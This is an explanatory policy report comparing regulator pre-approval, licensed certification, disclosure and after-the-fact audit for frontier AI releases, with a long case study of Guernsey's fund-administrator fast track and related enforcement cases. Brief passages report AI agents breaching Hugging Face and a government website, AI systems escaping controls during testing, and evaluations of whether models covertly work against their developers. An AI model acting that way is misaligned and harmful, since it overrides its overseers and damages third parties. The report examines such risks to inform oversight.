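# Third-party certification or regulator approval for frontier AI releases, and the problem of the paid certifier

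## What it means to approve, certify or file a model release

Third-party certification and regulator approval are two ways of checking a frontier AI model before its developer releases it. Under approval, a government agency examines the model and decides whether the developer may release it. Under certification, a body outside the company, usually a private one with a government licence, checks the model or the company against written requirements and signs a statement that the requirements have been met. Other industries have long used both, often together. US federal law requires neither for frontier AI. At the end of 2026, Congress had several bills pending that would change this in different directions.

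### The release, and why anyone would check it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those that run ChatGPT or Claude. Definitions vary, so a model could qualify under one and not another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Several laws and bills instead include models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which a developer can count before any testing. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a classified test of hacking ability, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold.

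Releasing a model means making it available outside its developer, to varying degrees. A company may open a model to a few partners, then sell access to everyone while keeping the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) on its own computers. Or it may publish the weights, after which anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. A check on release doesn't cover internal use, meaning the company's own use of the model. This is a real gap because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can do harm without ever reaching an outside customer. US agencies appear to share this concern. In October 2026, three of them published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI systems escape their controls during training or testing, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes.

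Governments want a check before release mainly because a model can harm people who never chose to use it. A firm that buys bad accounting software suffers for it and changes supplier, but if a model helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers, the harm falls on the hospital, which may never have dealt with the developer. Smaller cases have already happened. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it emerged in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Admissions of similar incidents followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website.

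The people at risk from a model are also badly placed to judge its safety. Much of the relevant information is confidential, some of it for good reason, and the rest takes an expert to interpret. The developer knows more, but it is racing competitors to market. Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressures a company's own safety staff to test less or sign off early. Lawsuits would deter some carelessness, but not much where the damage could exceed what the company could pay.

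People disagree about how large the danger is. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents leading labs have disclosed so far involved damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. The argument for checking models before release therefore relies on forecasts of what more capable models could do, and people who doubt those forecasts will want a lighter check or none.

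### Four arrangements

Proposals for such a check differ mostly in how much the state decides. The table runs from most to least.

| Arrangement | Who examines | Who decides on release | Who pays | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval | A government agency | The agency | The public, or the developer through a fee | The agency, politically and sometimes in court; the developer for harm |
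| Certification in place of approval | A licensed certifier | The certifier, by signing or refusing, under rules the state has set | Usually the developer | The certifier, through its licence and reputation; the developer for harm |
| Filing or disclosure | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, for harm and for false statements |
| Audit after the fact | An outside auditor, once the model is in use | The developer | Usually the developer | The developer for breaches; the auditor for a bad report |

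The last column is a simplification. How far an approval or a certificate protects a developer in court depends on the statute, which a legislature could write to grant or deny that protection.

Under **pre-approval**, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it, which reverses the normal rule for software. The usual comparison is to medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts that some Trump administration officials publicly likened their own plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US drug regulator, before the president signed an order that forbids that approach. The report *Certified Safe* had already urged governments in 2024 to seriously consider approval regulation.

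The American AI Security Act, a bill two members of the House introduced in November 2026, shows what approval might look like in practice. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model without a completed review, whereas a strict approval rule would make the developer wait.

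Under **certification in place of approval**, a certifier examines the model instead of the regulator. US bills and state laws often call the certifier an independent verification organisation, or IVO, meaning a private body that government has licensed or designated to assess AI developers or their models. The state decides in advance who may certify, and writes or endorses the published standard they check against. Each release then depends on the certifier's signature. Some financial regulators already work this way. Guernsey, for example, authorises a new investment fund within days on a licensed administrator's certificate. The nearest equivalent for AI in American law is California's SB 813, a preparatory step that has a state agency convene working groups on standards for IVOs.

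The word "certification" also covers something much weaker, a voluntary certificate. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, distinguishes voluntary from mandatory certification. A voluntary certificate helps buyers compare products, and a developer without one can still sell. A certificate that the law requires before release is a form of licensing. It blocks an uncertified model just as a regulator's refusal would, except that the certifier makes the decision instead of the regulator.

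Agencies and certifiers also differ in who pays them. An agency runs on public money or on fees set by law. A certifier normally works under client-pays, meaning that the firm it certifies both chooses and pays it. The certifier may be tempted to go easy on its client, but it also fears losing its licence or reputation. That fear has some basis. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by an advocacy group, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after signing off on Enron's books. The case can also be used to argue that this fear is not a sufficient safeguard, since it did not stop Andersen from signing.

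Under **filing or disclosure**, the developer hands over or publishes information but still decides whether to release the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act takes this approach by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which are their own written plans for finding and limiting severe risks. Filing costs little, and the release doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval. The public gets the developer's account of itself, which others can later use as evidence against it.

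Executive Order 14409 has features of both pre-approval and filing, so it does not fit neatly into the table. Developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and agencies can test it in that time. The government can therefore examine the model, as in pre-approval, but it has no power to refuse the release afterwards. That power matters most to a developer, and on this point the order belongs with filing.

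**Audit after the fact** brings in an outsider once the model is in use. Illinois has chosen annual audits, which can easily reach a model months after release or cover several models at once. Such an audit cannot prevent the first harm, and it affects releases indirectly, because companies anticipate it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. The paper also lists the company's costs, including the reviewer's fees and a good deal of staff time.

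Legislators can combine these arrangements. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would pair independent audits with emergency orders that let the government suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Under such a scheme, models don't need government approval before release.

### What a certificate can attest

A certificate is a signed statement, so its worth depends on what it states. For example, a developer's safety framework might promise to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a dangerous virus, and to add safeguards if the score passes a level the developer has chosen.

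A certifier could attest that the developer followed its own rules, which is a compliance audit. It would confirm that the tests were run, the scores were recorded and the safeguards were put in place where the framework called for them. Even this narrow check takes some interpretation, and Homewood and colleagues lay out options that range from reading the framework as it stands to turning it into a list of controls and checking for each one. A compliance audit doesn't assess whether the company set its rules at a sensible level, so a developer with lax rules can pass easily while one with strict rules fails. Homewood and colleagues use a separate term, adequacy review, for assessing whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk.

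Or the certifier could attest that the developer met an outside standard. Someone outside the company has then decided which test to run, how to run it and what score is too high, so two certifiers looking at the same model should reach the same answer. This is a stronger statement if a demanding standard exists, which is a lot to assume at present. The Transparency Coalition counts only one generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body, issued in 2023 for voluntary use. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing on the condition that there are meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives to comply with them.

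Most people would like to be told that the model is safe. In the virus example, that would mean that the tests measured everything the model can do, that no user will find a way around the safeguards, and that no later change to the model or the software around it will undo them. A certifier can gather evidence on each of these, but it cannot observe them the way it can observe whether a test took place. An accurate audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks. And calling a model "safe" involves a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, on which two competent examiners with the same data could disagree.

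In practice, readers may mistake a certificate of compliance for a certificate of safety. Auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the public's belief that an audit guarantees more than the auditor has undertaken to find out. People tend to assume, for example, that a clean financial audit means there was no fraud. A "certified" frontier model would invite the same mistake, probably in a worse form, because few readers could tell from the certificate what the certifier had tested.

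Outside experts can also produce evidence about safety without certifying anything. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, Apollo will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. This addresses safety more directly than most compliance audits would, but it results in reports, and OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

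### The law in December 2026

No US federal statute requires approval or a certificate before a developer releases a frontier model. Government testing is voluntary, and Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The White House completed the voluntary testing framework in August but had not made it public by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Bills and drafts were circulating in Congress as of 4 December,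 but there was no clear consensus, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some states have gone further. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists California's transparency law, in effect since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and the annual independent compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

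### The decision inside an approval

Approving a model release means assessing what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, then deciding that the public should bear the remaining risk. A private certifier can do the assessment, and may have better engineers for it than an agency. The decision is harder to delegate, because a certifier has no mandate to accept risks on other people's behalf. It can only apply a decision that a public body has already made and written into the standard.

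The state can separate assessment from the release decision and keep the decision for itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA Director both set the threshold for a covered model and rule on which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, act as assessors while federal agencies keep the final authorisation. Under the fund regulators' method, which goes further, the certificate largely determines the decision. Under what conditions could a certificate replace the regulator's decision on a frontier model?

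## How a fund administrator's certificate stands in for the regulator's review

Guernsey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, has had a fast track for certain investment funds since February 2005. A fund pools investors' money and gives it to a manager to invest, and every Guernsey fund needs authorisation or registration from the island's regulator, the Guernsey Financial Services Commission (GFSC). On the ordinary route, GFSC staff look into the promoter and review the fund's documents themselves. For a Qualifying Investor Fund (QIF), which only wealthy, professional or experienced investors may enter, a licensed fund administrator does most of this work, and the GFSC decides within three working days.

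The GFSC calls the arrangement a "self-certification programme", a confusing name because the administrator issues the certificate, not the promoter. The administrator is a separate firm with its own GFSC licence. The law firm Carey Olsen's *Guernsey Investment Funds Guide 2025 (Chambers)* (2025) describes the administrator as scrutinising the fund and its promoter in the GFSC's place. The guide reports that more than 1,340 funds were based or administered in Guernsey in June 2024, holding over $530 billion. Those totals cover every type of fund, including the many that the GFSC reviewed itself.

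### Examining the promoter

Suppose two partners leave a large London investment firm to start their own. They plan to set up a fund in Guernsey, raise money from pension schemes and buy small manufacturing companies. As the fund's promoters, they approach an administrator on the island, which must satisfy itself that they are "fit and proper", the usual regulatory phrase for people who can be trusted with other people's money. The GFSC's *Qualifying Investor Funds* (2021), the guidance that administrators follow, divides this into integrity, solvency and competence.

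To assess integrity, the administrator checks the past five years for serious disciplinary action by a regulator or professional body, and for convictions for fraud or dishonesty. A poor reputation counts against a promoter even if the administrator finds neither. The new firm has no history, so the administrator judges the partners by their careers, and the GFSC expects the administrator to contact their former employers directly.

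A firm that has just opened has more difficulty showing that it is solvent. An established promoter can produce audited accounts and, if a foreign regulator supervises it, evidence that it has met that regulator's capital requirements. The partners have no such accounts, so the administrator considers their financial projections and asks whether either has ever been responsible for keeping a business solvent. If either was a director of a company that went into liquidation, the administrator has to consider what part that partner played.

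The best evidence of competence is a good record in similar business. If a fund will buy manufacturers, two people who have spent ten years doing that have an easier case than two who have traded currencies. The administrator also considers any significant complaints against them at previous firms, and whether the new firm has enough skilled staff.

Most of these questions can be answered from accounts, public registers or a former employer's files, whereas someone certifying a frontier model would have to judge how it will behave when strangers use it. The administrator must still use a good deal of judgement, because the guidance does not say how many complaints are too many, or how much experience makes up for a new firm's lack of a record.

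The administrator must write down its findings and conclusions. If it finds something whose importance it can't assess, such as an old dispute between one of the partners and a foreign regulator, the guidance tells it to consult GFSC staff before filing. The certificate therefore replaces the regulator's own inquiry only where the administrator has no serious doubts or doesn't disclose them.

### The declarations and the file

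The administrator then signs the application form. In it, the firm declares that it has done enough due diligence (the checks a business makes on someone before dealing with them) to be satisfied that:

- the promoter and associated parties are fit and proper;
- effective procedures restrict the fund to qualified investors;
- the fund clearly discloses its economic rationale and the risks that come with it.

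When the regime was new, this confirmation took up a single page, according to Carey Olsen's *Qualifying Investor Funds Regime In Guernsey (QIFs)* (2006).

These declarations cover the administrator's own work and opinion, and do not guarantee that the promoter is honest. If the two partners had deceived a diligent administrator, its declarations would still have been true when it signed them. The GFSC would have a case against the administrator only if its checks had been poor or its declarations misleading.

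The rest of the file consists of the final prospectus, the agreement that investors sign, the fund's constitution, all its material contracts and the fee. The fee is £4,795, according to Walkers' *A Comparison Of Guernsey Funds Regimes* (2025), another law firm's guide. The promoter's controllers, directors and senior managers fill in personal questionnaires. Open-ended funds, which let investors take their money out on demand, also need a certificate from a lawyer or the fund's manager. A fund that wants an exemption from one of the rules must ask for it at least three working days before it files.

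GFSC staff still assess each application, send back questions and pass it to a decision-maker, so the authorisation is legally the regulator's act. But three days is little time to investigate two people's careers, and the declarations are meant to make that investigation unnecessary.

### How the clock runs

The three days start only when the file is complete. According to GFSC's *Qualifying Investor Funds (“QIF”)*, the regulator's page for applicants, staff may also restart the three days if an application raises substantial issues. They refer minor queries to the administrator and aim to settle them within the three days. If nobody answers the GFSC's queries for three months, it may archive the application, and the promoter must then reapply. The administrator's checks and the lawyers' drafting come before the three days, and the GFSC sets no time limit for either.

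The two partners would probably wait longer than three days anyway. If they want a Guernsey management company to run the fund, the GFSC must license that company before authorising the fund. In the first years of the fast track, such companies still went through the GFSC's full assessment, which took away much of the benefit. In October 2008 the GFSC offered to license them within ten business days, under its *Licence Applications for Entities Acting in Respect of Qualifying Investor Funds*. Carey Olsen's 2025 guide says the ten days run alongside the fund's application.

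The GFSC did more of the review itself under those licensing rules. A fund's administrator keeps its evidence and produces it if the regulator asks, but an administrator vouching for a management company had to submit its due diligence file with the application, so that staff could test its assurances before deciding. The 2008 guidance explains that this was because the law required the Commission to consider every licence application formally and gave it no power to skip any part. The administrator also had more to check. It looked back ten years for disciplinary action instead of five, verified employment history with independent sources and collected evidence of at least two years' good record in the same kind of investment. The certificate therefore helped with an inquiry the regulator still had to make into a management company, whereas for a fund it largely replaces that inquiry.

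The time the certificate saves depends on how long ordinary authorisation takes, and estimates of that vary. Before 2005 it took four to six weeks, according to Carey Olsen's 2006 note. Walkers now quotes six to eight weeks for ordinary authorised funds, though Mondaq's *Guernsey authorised funds* still gives four to six. For closed-ended funds, whose investors have no right to withdraw on demand, the GFSC says in *Authorised Closed-ended Investment Schemes* that it aims to respond to ordinary applications within 45 business days, or nine weeks, but that this time is indicative and not binding.

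Comparing nine weeks with three days exaggerates the time saved. An ordinary open-ended fund goes through outline, interim and formal authorisation, according to GFSC's *Authorised Open-ended Investment Schemes*. Carey Olsen's guide gives 28, ten and seven business days for these stages, which add up to the same nine weeks. Outline authorisation is an approval in principle, and the final documents are due only at the last stage, so the regulator can do much of its review while the lawyers are still drafting. A QIF's promoter has to finish the drafting before the three days begin. The promoter also still has to wait to be investigated, though now by the administrator instead of the regulator.

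The regulator uses the same method for two other types of fund. It also decides on registered funds within three working days. The GFSC's *Investment FAQs* says this speed is possible because the administrator must give the regulator warranties, or formal assurances, about the promoter and the prospectus. Approval of a Private Investment Fund, a type Guernsey introduced in 2016, takes one business day. These funds are for sophisticated investors, or for the members and employees of one family, and according to the GFSC's *Fast Track Regime* they need neither an auditor nor a manager.

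| Type of fund | Who investigates the promoter | Time for the regulator's decision | Who may invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary authorised fund | The GFSC | Six to eight weeks (Walkers); 45 business days (GFSC's aim for closed-ended funds) | Anyone, except in one professional class |
| Qualifying Investor Fund | The administrator | Three business days | Qualified investors |
| Registered fund | The administrator | Three business days | Anyone |
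| Private Investment Fund | The administrator | One business day | Qualifying private investors, or one family and its employees |

The administrator's duties are also somewhat lighter for the one-day fund than for a QIF. For a QIF, the promoter should have a "high" reputation, and the administrator should speak to the former employers of people at a new firm. The GFSC's *Private Investment Fund Guidance* (2025) calls for a "good" reputation and omits the line about former employers. It says that administrators "may wish to consider" past complaints against the people behind a new promoter, a check that the QIF guidance treats as necessary. The differences are small, and many administrators may do the same work for both.

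### What supports the declarations

A regulator that relies on someone else's signature needs a way to make the signatory careful. The GFSC expects an administrator to hold documents that support each declaration and to produce them immediately on request. Its staff also review administrators' due diligence later, as part of their general monitoring of licensed firms. GFSC (2021) provides for the same kind of back-check in the guidance on registered funds.

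If the back-check turns up a defective or misleading declaration, the GFSC says it would act against the administrator and, in appropriate cases, exclude it from the programme. An excluded administrator could lose business, because a promoter who wants an answer in three days would have to go to a competitor. For registered funds, the GFSC may also count an unsupported warranty against the administrator when it considers whether the firm is still fit to hold its licence. Under Guernsey's 1987 investor protection law, it was also a crime to knowingly or recklessly give false information in connection with a fund application.

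The administrator remains responsible after the fund opens. It must keep its checks on the promoter up to date and consult the GFSC if it learns of something that might matter. Carey Olsen noted in 2006 that it must also monitor compliance with what it certified. Monitoring should be easier for an administrator than for an inspector who visits once, because the administrator keeps the fund's records and can notice when payments stop making sense.

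These safeguards depend on someone checking the administrators' work. The GFSC does not appear to publish how many due diligence files it requests each year, how it chooses them or how often it has excluded an administrator. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether an administrator who did careless due diligence would be likely to get caught.

### What the certificate leaves to the investor

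The third declaration covers only whether the fund clearly discloses its rationale and risks, and no one certifies that the investment is good. The two partners' fund can pass even if they plan to overpay for badly run factories, as long as its documents explain the strategy and warn of the risks. Investors have to acknowledge that they could lose all or a substantial part of their money.

The GFSC accepts this because it lets only qualified investors into the fund, defined as those able to evaluate its risks and bear the loss. Governments and investment businesses qualify as professional investors, as does any individual who initially invests at least $100,000. Experienced investors are people who have traded often enough, and in large enough amounts, that the GFSC can expect them to understand what they are buying, or who have a certificate from an investment adviser that they have taken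 independent advice. Knowledgeable employees are people who work, or recently worked, in relevant non-clerical roles at firms connected with the fund or in the investment business.

The $100,000 test measures wealth more than understanding. Someone who has just sold a house or inherited money could pass it without ever having bought a share. Investors also declare for themselves which group they belong to. The administrator attests that effective procedures are in place, and GFSC staff may examine those procedures later.

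Guernsey's compensation scheme covers only Class A funds, an older type of open-ended fund meant for the general public. It pays up to £60,000 per investor and £5 million in total in any year, and nobody has ever used it. Closed-ended funds, the most common kind in Guernsey, have no compensation scheme, whether authorised or registered, and neither do the other open-ended classes. The partners' investors would therefore bear the whole loss unless they could recover something from the people responsible.

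A light check on these terms can reasonably be defended, because the people who stand to lose chose to invest, were told of the risk and can mostly afford the loss. But this doesn't explain why Guernsey uses the same method for registered funds. According to Walkers, anyone may invest in those, and they have no compensation scheme either.

### Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas

Other offshore centres also rely on administrators, to different degrees. In Jersey, a Jersey Private Fund must have a "designated service provider", a local firm regulated by the Jersey Financial Services Commission (JFSC). According to the JFSC's *Garfield Bennett Trust Company Limited*, this firm is responsible for due diligence on the fund and its promoter. It must also ensure that every investor is eligible and that the fund follows the rules against money laundering. The job is close to that of a Guernsey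 administrator, but with more emphasis on preventing money laundering.

Under the Cayman Islands' Mutual Funds Act, an "administered" fund has its principal office at a licensed administrator. Before taking the fund on, the administrator must satisfy itself that each promoter has a sound reputation and that people with enough expertise will run the fund and conduct its business properly. If it later has reason to believe that the fund is becoming insolvent or harming its investors, it must tell the regulator. On paper, this duty to report a client is stronger than Guernsey's instruction to consult staff about problems of uncertain importance.

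The Bahamas delegated the most to administrators. Its Investment Funds Act of 2003 let some of them license certain funds themselves, so a private firm made the decision that the GFSC still makes in Guernsey. A new Act replaced that law in 2019.

### What regulators have found when they looked

The published record consists mainly of sanctions, and the Jersey case concerns the checks that a certifier is supposed to make. In July 2025 the JFSC fined Garfield Bennett Trust Company £86,803.19 for negligent failures at five private funds between October 2020 and March 2022. The firm had never looked after this kind of fund. It began with procedures meant for its trust business, and the new ones it later wrote did not explain what a Jersey Private Fund was or who could invest in one. As a result, it put forward several investors who would not have met the criteria. Its compliance staff had raised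 concerns about investors' eligibility and the checks on where their money came from, but the firm still took on some of the investors without completing those checks.

One of the firm's employees also had a conflict of interest, because the employee was to receive a share of the funds' fees and part of that share would go to a large investor who was introducing other investors. The employee attended meetings about taking on new investors before the firm had recorded the conflict. The JFSC identified no loss to investors, and it halved the fine because the firm settled early. An outside consultant, whom the firm appointed after the JFSC had raised concerns, made the serious findings. The firm did very little monitoring of its own, so the failures might well have continued without the regulator's prompting.

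The GFSC's *Louvre Fund Services Limited, Kevin Gilligan, Charles Peter Gervais Tracy* (2020) describes a Guernsey administrator of a registered fund that invested in natural resources. Louvre could not satisfactorily prove that the fund owned its assets, where they all were or exactly how many it had bought, largely because Louvre had relied on the investment adviser's spoken reports. A director of the fund once sold it his own assets without an independent valuation or the board's prior approval. Two of Louvre's directors sat on the fund's board at various times, but this didn't give Louvre better control.

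At another fund, Louvre researched the background of a dealer who was buying assets for the fund from his own company, but the research was about a different person. Louvre also found in March 2018 that it held incomplete due diligence on about 64% of its investors. In 2020 the GFSC fined the firm and four directors a total of £203,000, and banned two of the directors from senior positions, one for about six years and the other for about three and a half. It had already fined Louvre £42,000 in 2016, and fined the same two directors, over the firm's work for another fund (Hastings, 2016, *Guernsey regulator fines Louvre Fund and two directors*). The 2020 sanctions did not include withdrawing the firm's licence or excluding it from the fast track.

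Louvre's failures mostly concern how it ran funds after they had opened, and the GFSC did not find that it had signed a false declaration to get one approved. The nearest published case of a false assurance involves a trust company, not a fund administrator. The GFSC had told licensed firms to review their compliance arrangements, and in August 2014 the company confirmed that it had done so. Three months later the company itself corrected the record, admitting that 56% of its periodic client reviews were outstanding. The GFSC's *Mr William Stephen Cairns and Mr Du Preez Gert Vermeulen* (2023) concludes that the confirmation had misled the regulator. GFSC inspectors found widespread failings at the company in 2015 and serious ones again in 2017. The regulator fined and banned the two former directors in 2023, more than eight years after the confirmation.

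Promoters and managers can also deceive the regulator directly. When Iskandar Karam applied in 2018 in connection with a new fund and its manager, he wrote that he had been a board member of a company since March 2002. According to the GFSC's *Mr Iskander Karam* (2024), the company did not exist until 2012 and never had a board. He also claimed to sit on the advisory committee of a chamber of commerce, but the chamber was his wife's company and had no such committee. Checking the company register would have shown that the 2002 date was false, but the GFSC began its investigation only in June 2020, after both the fund and the manager had gone into administration. It fined him £10,000 and banned him for two years.

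The GFSC does not say in its statement whether Karam's fund was on the fast track, so the case may not count against an administrator's certificate. But it weakens the assumption that an application is safer without a certificate, because the regulator had the false questionnaire for more than two years. The GFSC also says that it lacks the resources to verify everything it receives "and nor should it have to", which is an argument for having administrators do the checking. The same lack of resources means that the GFSC is unlikely to notice when an administrator has not done the checking.

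The largest loss involved a registered fund. The Providence group told investors that it earned high returns by buying unpaid invoices in Brazil. Walkers' *Guernsey Court of Appeal clarifies directors duties and regulatory standards* (2025) recounts that it was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones, and that it collapsed in 2016. Channel Island investors had about £40 million in it, according to Bailiwick Express' *Providence settlement approved*. Earlier accounts had described many of them as elderly or vulnerable, unlike the investors for whom the QIF rules are intended.

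The GFSC's official register, *Regulated Entities*, lists Providence Investment Funds PCC as a registered closed-ended fund. An administrator vouches for funds of this type, but the register does not show who vouched for Providence or what checks they made, so Providence is not a proven case of a false certificate. It does show that a fund of this type can be part of a large fraud, and that a prospectus can disclose a rationale clearly and still be a lie.

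Holding people to account afterwards took a decade. *BIG Win for GFSC as Privy Council Refuses Final Appeals*, by the compliance consultancy Comsure, reports that the GFSC put the fund and its manager into administration and, in March 2021, sanctioned three former directors of Guernsey companies in the group. The directors appealed, and in 2024 Guernsey's Royal Court set aside some of the findings and sent the matter back to the regulator. The case then went to the Court of Appeal. Comsure's *35k fine 8 year prohibition end of Guernsey's longest GFSC enforcement war* reports that one of the three ended up with a £35,000 fine and an eight-year ban in 2026. The courts have affected sanctions on administrators too. The GFSC's *Bordeaux Services Guernsey Limited, Peter Gordon Radford, Neal Anthony Meader* is a revised public statement about an administrator, issued in light of the Royal Court's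 comments.

In a press release about the Providence appeal, the GFSC defended its approach by arguing that all supervision depends "to a great degree on interacting with people who tell the truth", and that no jurisdiction could afford a system that stopped every determined fraudster. This is partly fair, and a full review by the regulator might also have missed the fraud. But the defence is weaker where the certifier could have found the problem by asking for an invoice or searching for the right person's name.

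There is no published error rate for administrators' certificates. To calculate one, the GFSC would need to repeat the checks on a random sample of certified funds and count how many promoters or procedures should have failed. The sanctions can't substitute for this, because they come from cases that attracted attention, often after something had gone wrong. They are few compared with the number of funds on the island, which could mean that administrators generally do the work well. It could equally mean that the regulator seldom looks, or that most weak checks do no visible harm because most promoters are honest. There is no published error rate for the GFSC's own reviews either.

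### Woodford and Link

The best-known recent failure of a paid overseer in the fund business happened in the UK. Link Fund Solutions was the "authorised corporate director" of the Woodford Equity Income Fund, the firm legally responsible for operating it. Link delegated the choice of investments to the company of Neil Woodford, then one of Britain's most famous fund managers, and had to supervise what he did. Its role was broader than a Guernsey administrator's, because it had continuing control over the fund and could suspend it. Its job also did not include certifying a promoter so that the regulator could skip its own review. The case is therefore closer to the administrator's continuing duty to monitor than to its three declarations, though in both countries the overseer depends for its business on the people it oversees.

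The fund held about £10 billion at its peak in 2017. It allowed investors to withdraw on any working day, but a growing part of its money was in companies whose shares were hard to sell quickly. As performance fell and investors left, Woodford sold the shares he could, which left the remaining investors with a larger proportion of hard-to-sell shares. In June 2019 Link suspended withdrawals, trapping around 300,000 people with more than £3.5 billion in the fund, which never reopened.

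In 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority concluded that Link had failed to use due skill, care and diligence in overseeing the fund's liquidity, meaning its ability to pay out investors who wanted to leave. The authority publicly censured Link and said it would have fined the firm £50 million if Link had not agreed to contribute to a scheme paying investors up to £230 million. In August 2025, the authority decided to fine Woodford and his company almost £46 million between them, and both challenged the decision before a tribunal.

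## The case for approval by a regulator before release

Link and Guernsey's fund administrators earned their fees from the people they were supposed to check. Supporters of pre-approval would have a government agency decide whether a frontier model can be released, because an agency has no clients to lose. They also argue that withdrawing a model after it has helped someone make and spread a new virus would not end the epidemic, whereas a court can sometimes recover part of the money when a fund collapses.

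*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper for the centre-left Washington think tank Third Way, calls for a mandatory safety review of each new frontier model before release and a ban on releasing any model that fails. Sexton accepts that AI-enabled catastrophes are still theoretical, but argues that the capabilities behind them, especially in hacking, already exist.

Supporters also say that an agency would learn more if it had the power to refuse approval. Developers know far more about their models than anyone outside, and under voluntary disclosure they choose what to share. A developer that needs approval has to produce evidence that satisfies the agency, which can ask for more. Sexton adds that a government agency could draw on classified intelligence about threats more easily than a private company.

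The other main argument is precedent. Sexton notes that the US already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a weak example, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, but medicines are a good one. In 1937 a drug company sold a liquid form of a common strep throat treatment after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended this to 180 days and also required trials of effectiveness.

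Sexton's memo argues more firmly for requiring approval before release than for any particular approver. He would accept licensed private verifiers in place of an agency, as long as someone has to decide before release whether to block the model. He also wants any block to be temporary and reversible where possible, and would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first.

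### Tests joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. They explain that this works because the power to withhold approval lets the regulator insist on a particular experiment, and the results give it grounds to refuse.

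Many rules give the government either evidence about a product or the power to refuse it, but not both. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, developers had to report certain test results to the government, but the government could not block a model because of them. When a company applies for a licence by filling in a form, an official can refuse it but has little evidence to go on.

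The combination also changes how companies behave. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would, so the company does more testing. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this testing accounts for most of the cost, and the agency's decision for comparatively little. Drug companies also make more of their profit from new products than from old ones, so even a successful company needs the regulator's good opinion for its next application. Under client-pays, the certifier needs the company's good opinion instead.

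When a regulator must approve a product, the company still supplies the evidence. The FDA sets terms for clinical trials and observes them, but the drug company conducts them and submits the results. An AI developer would probably do much of its own testing too. *Certified Safe* lists fraudulent reporting of experiments among the problems an AI regulator would face.

After approving a drug, the FDA can still require further studies, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell treat these powers as complements to the power to refuse approval, because some risks appear only once many people use a product.

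### Five stages, from plan to release

*Certified Safe* outlines a possible version of such a system for frontier models, based mainly on type certification, the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new model of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee a model through five stages, and the developer would need the agency's agreement to move from one to the next.

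In the first stage, a developer planning a successor to its best model would discuss the plan informally with the agency and report how much computing it expects to use for training. If the total is below 10²⁶ operations, the developer could normally go ahead without further review. Every model that existed when *Certified Safe* appeared in August 2024 was below that threshold.

In the **second stage** the developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model's design and data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It must also predict how capable the model will be at several points during training, with a margin of error. A board of agency officials and independent experts examines these predictions closely, because the precautions depend on them. This stage comes before training because a trained model is a file that someone could steal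 before the developer releases it.

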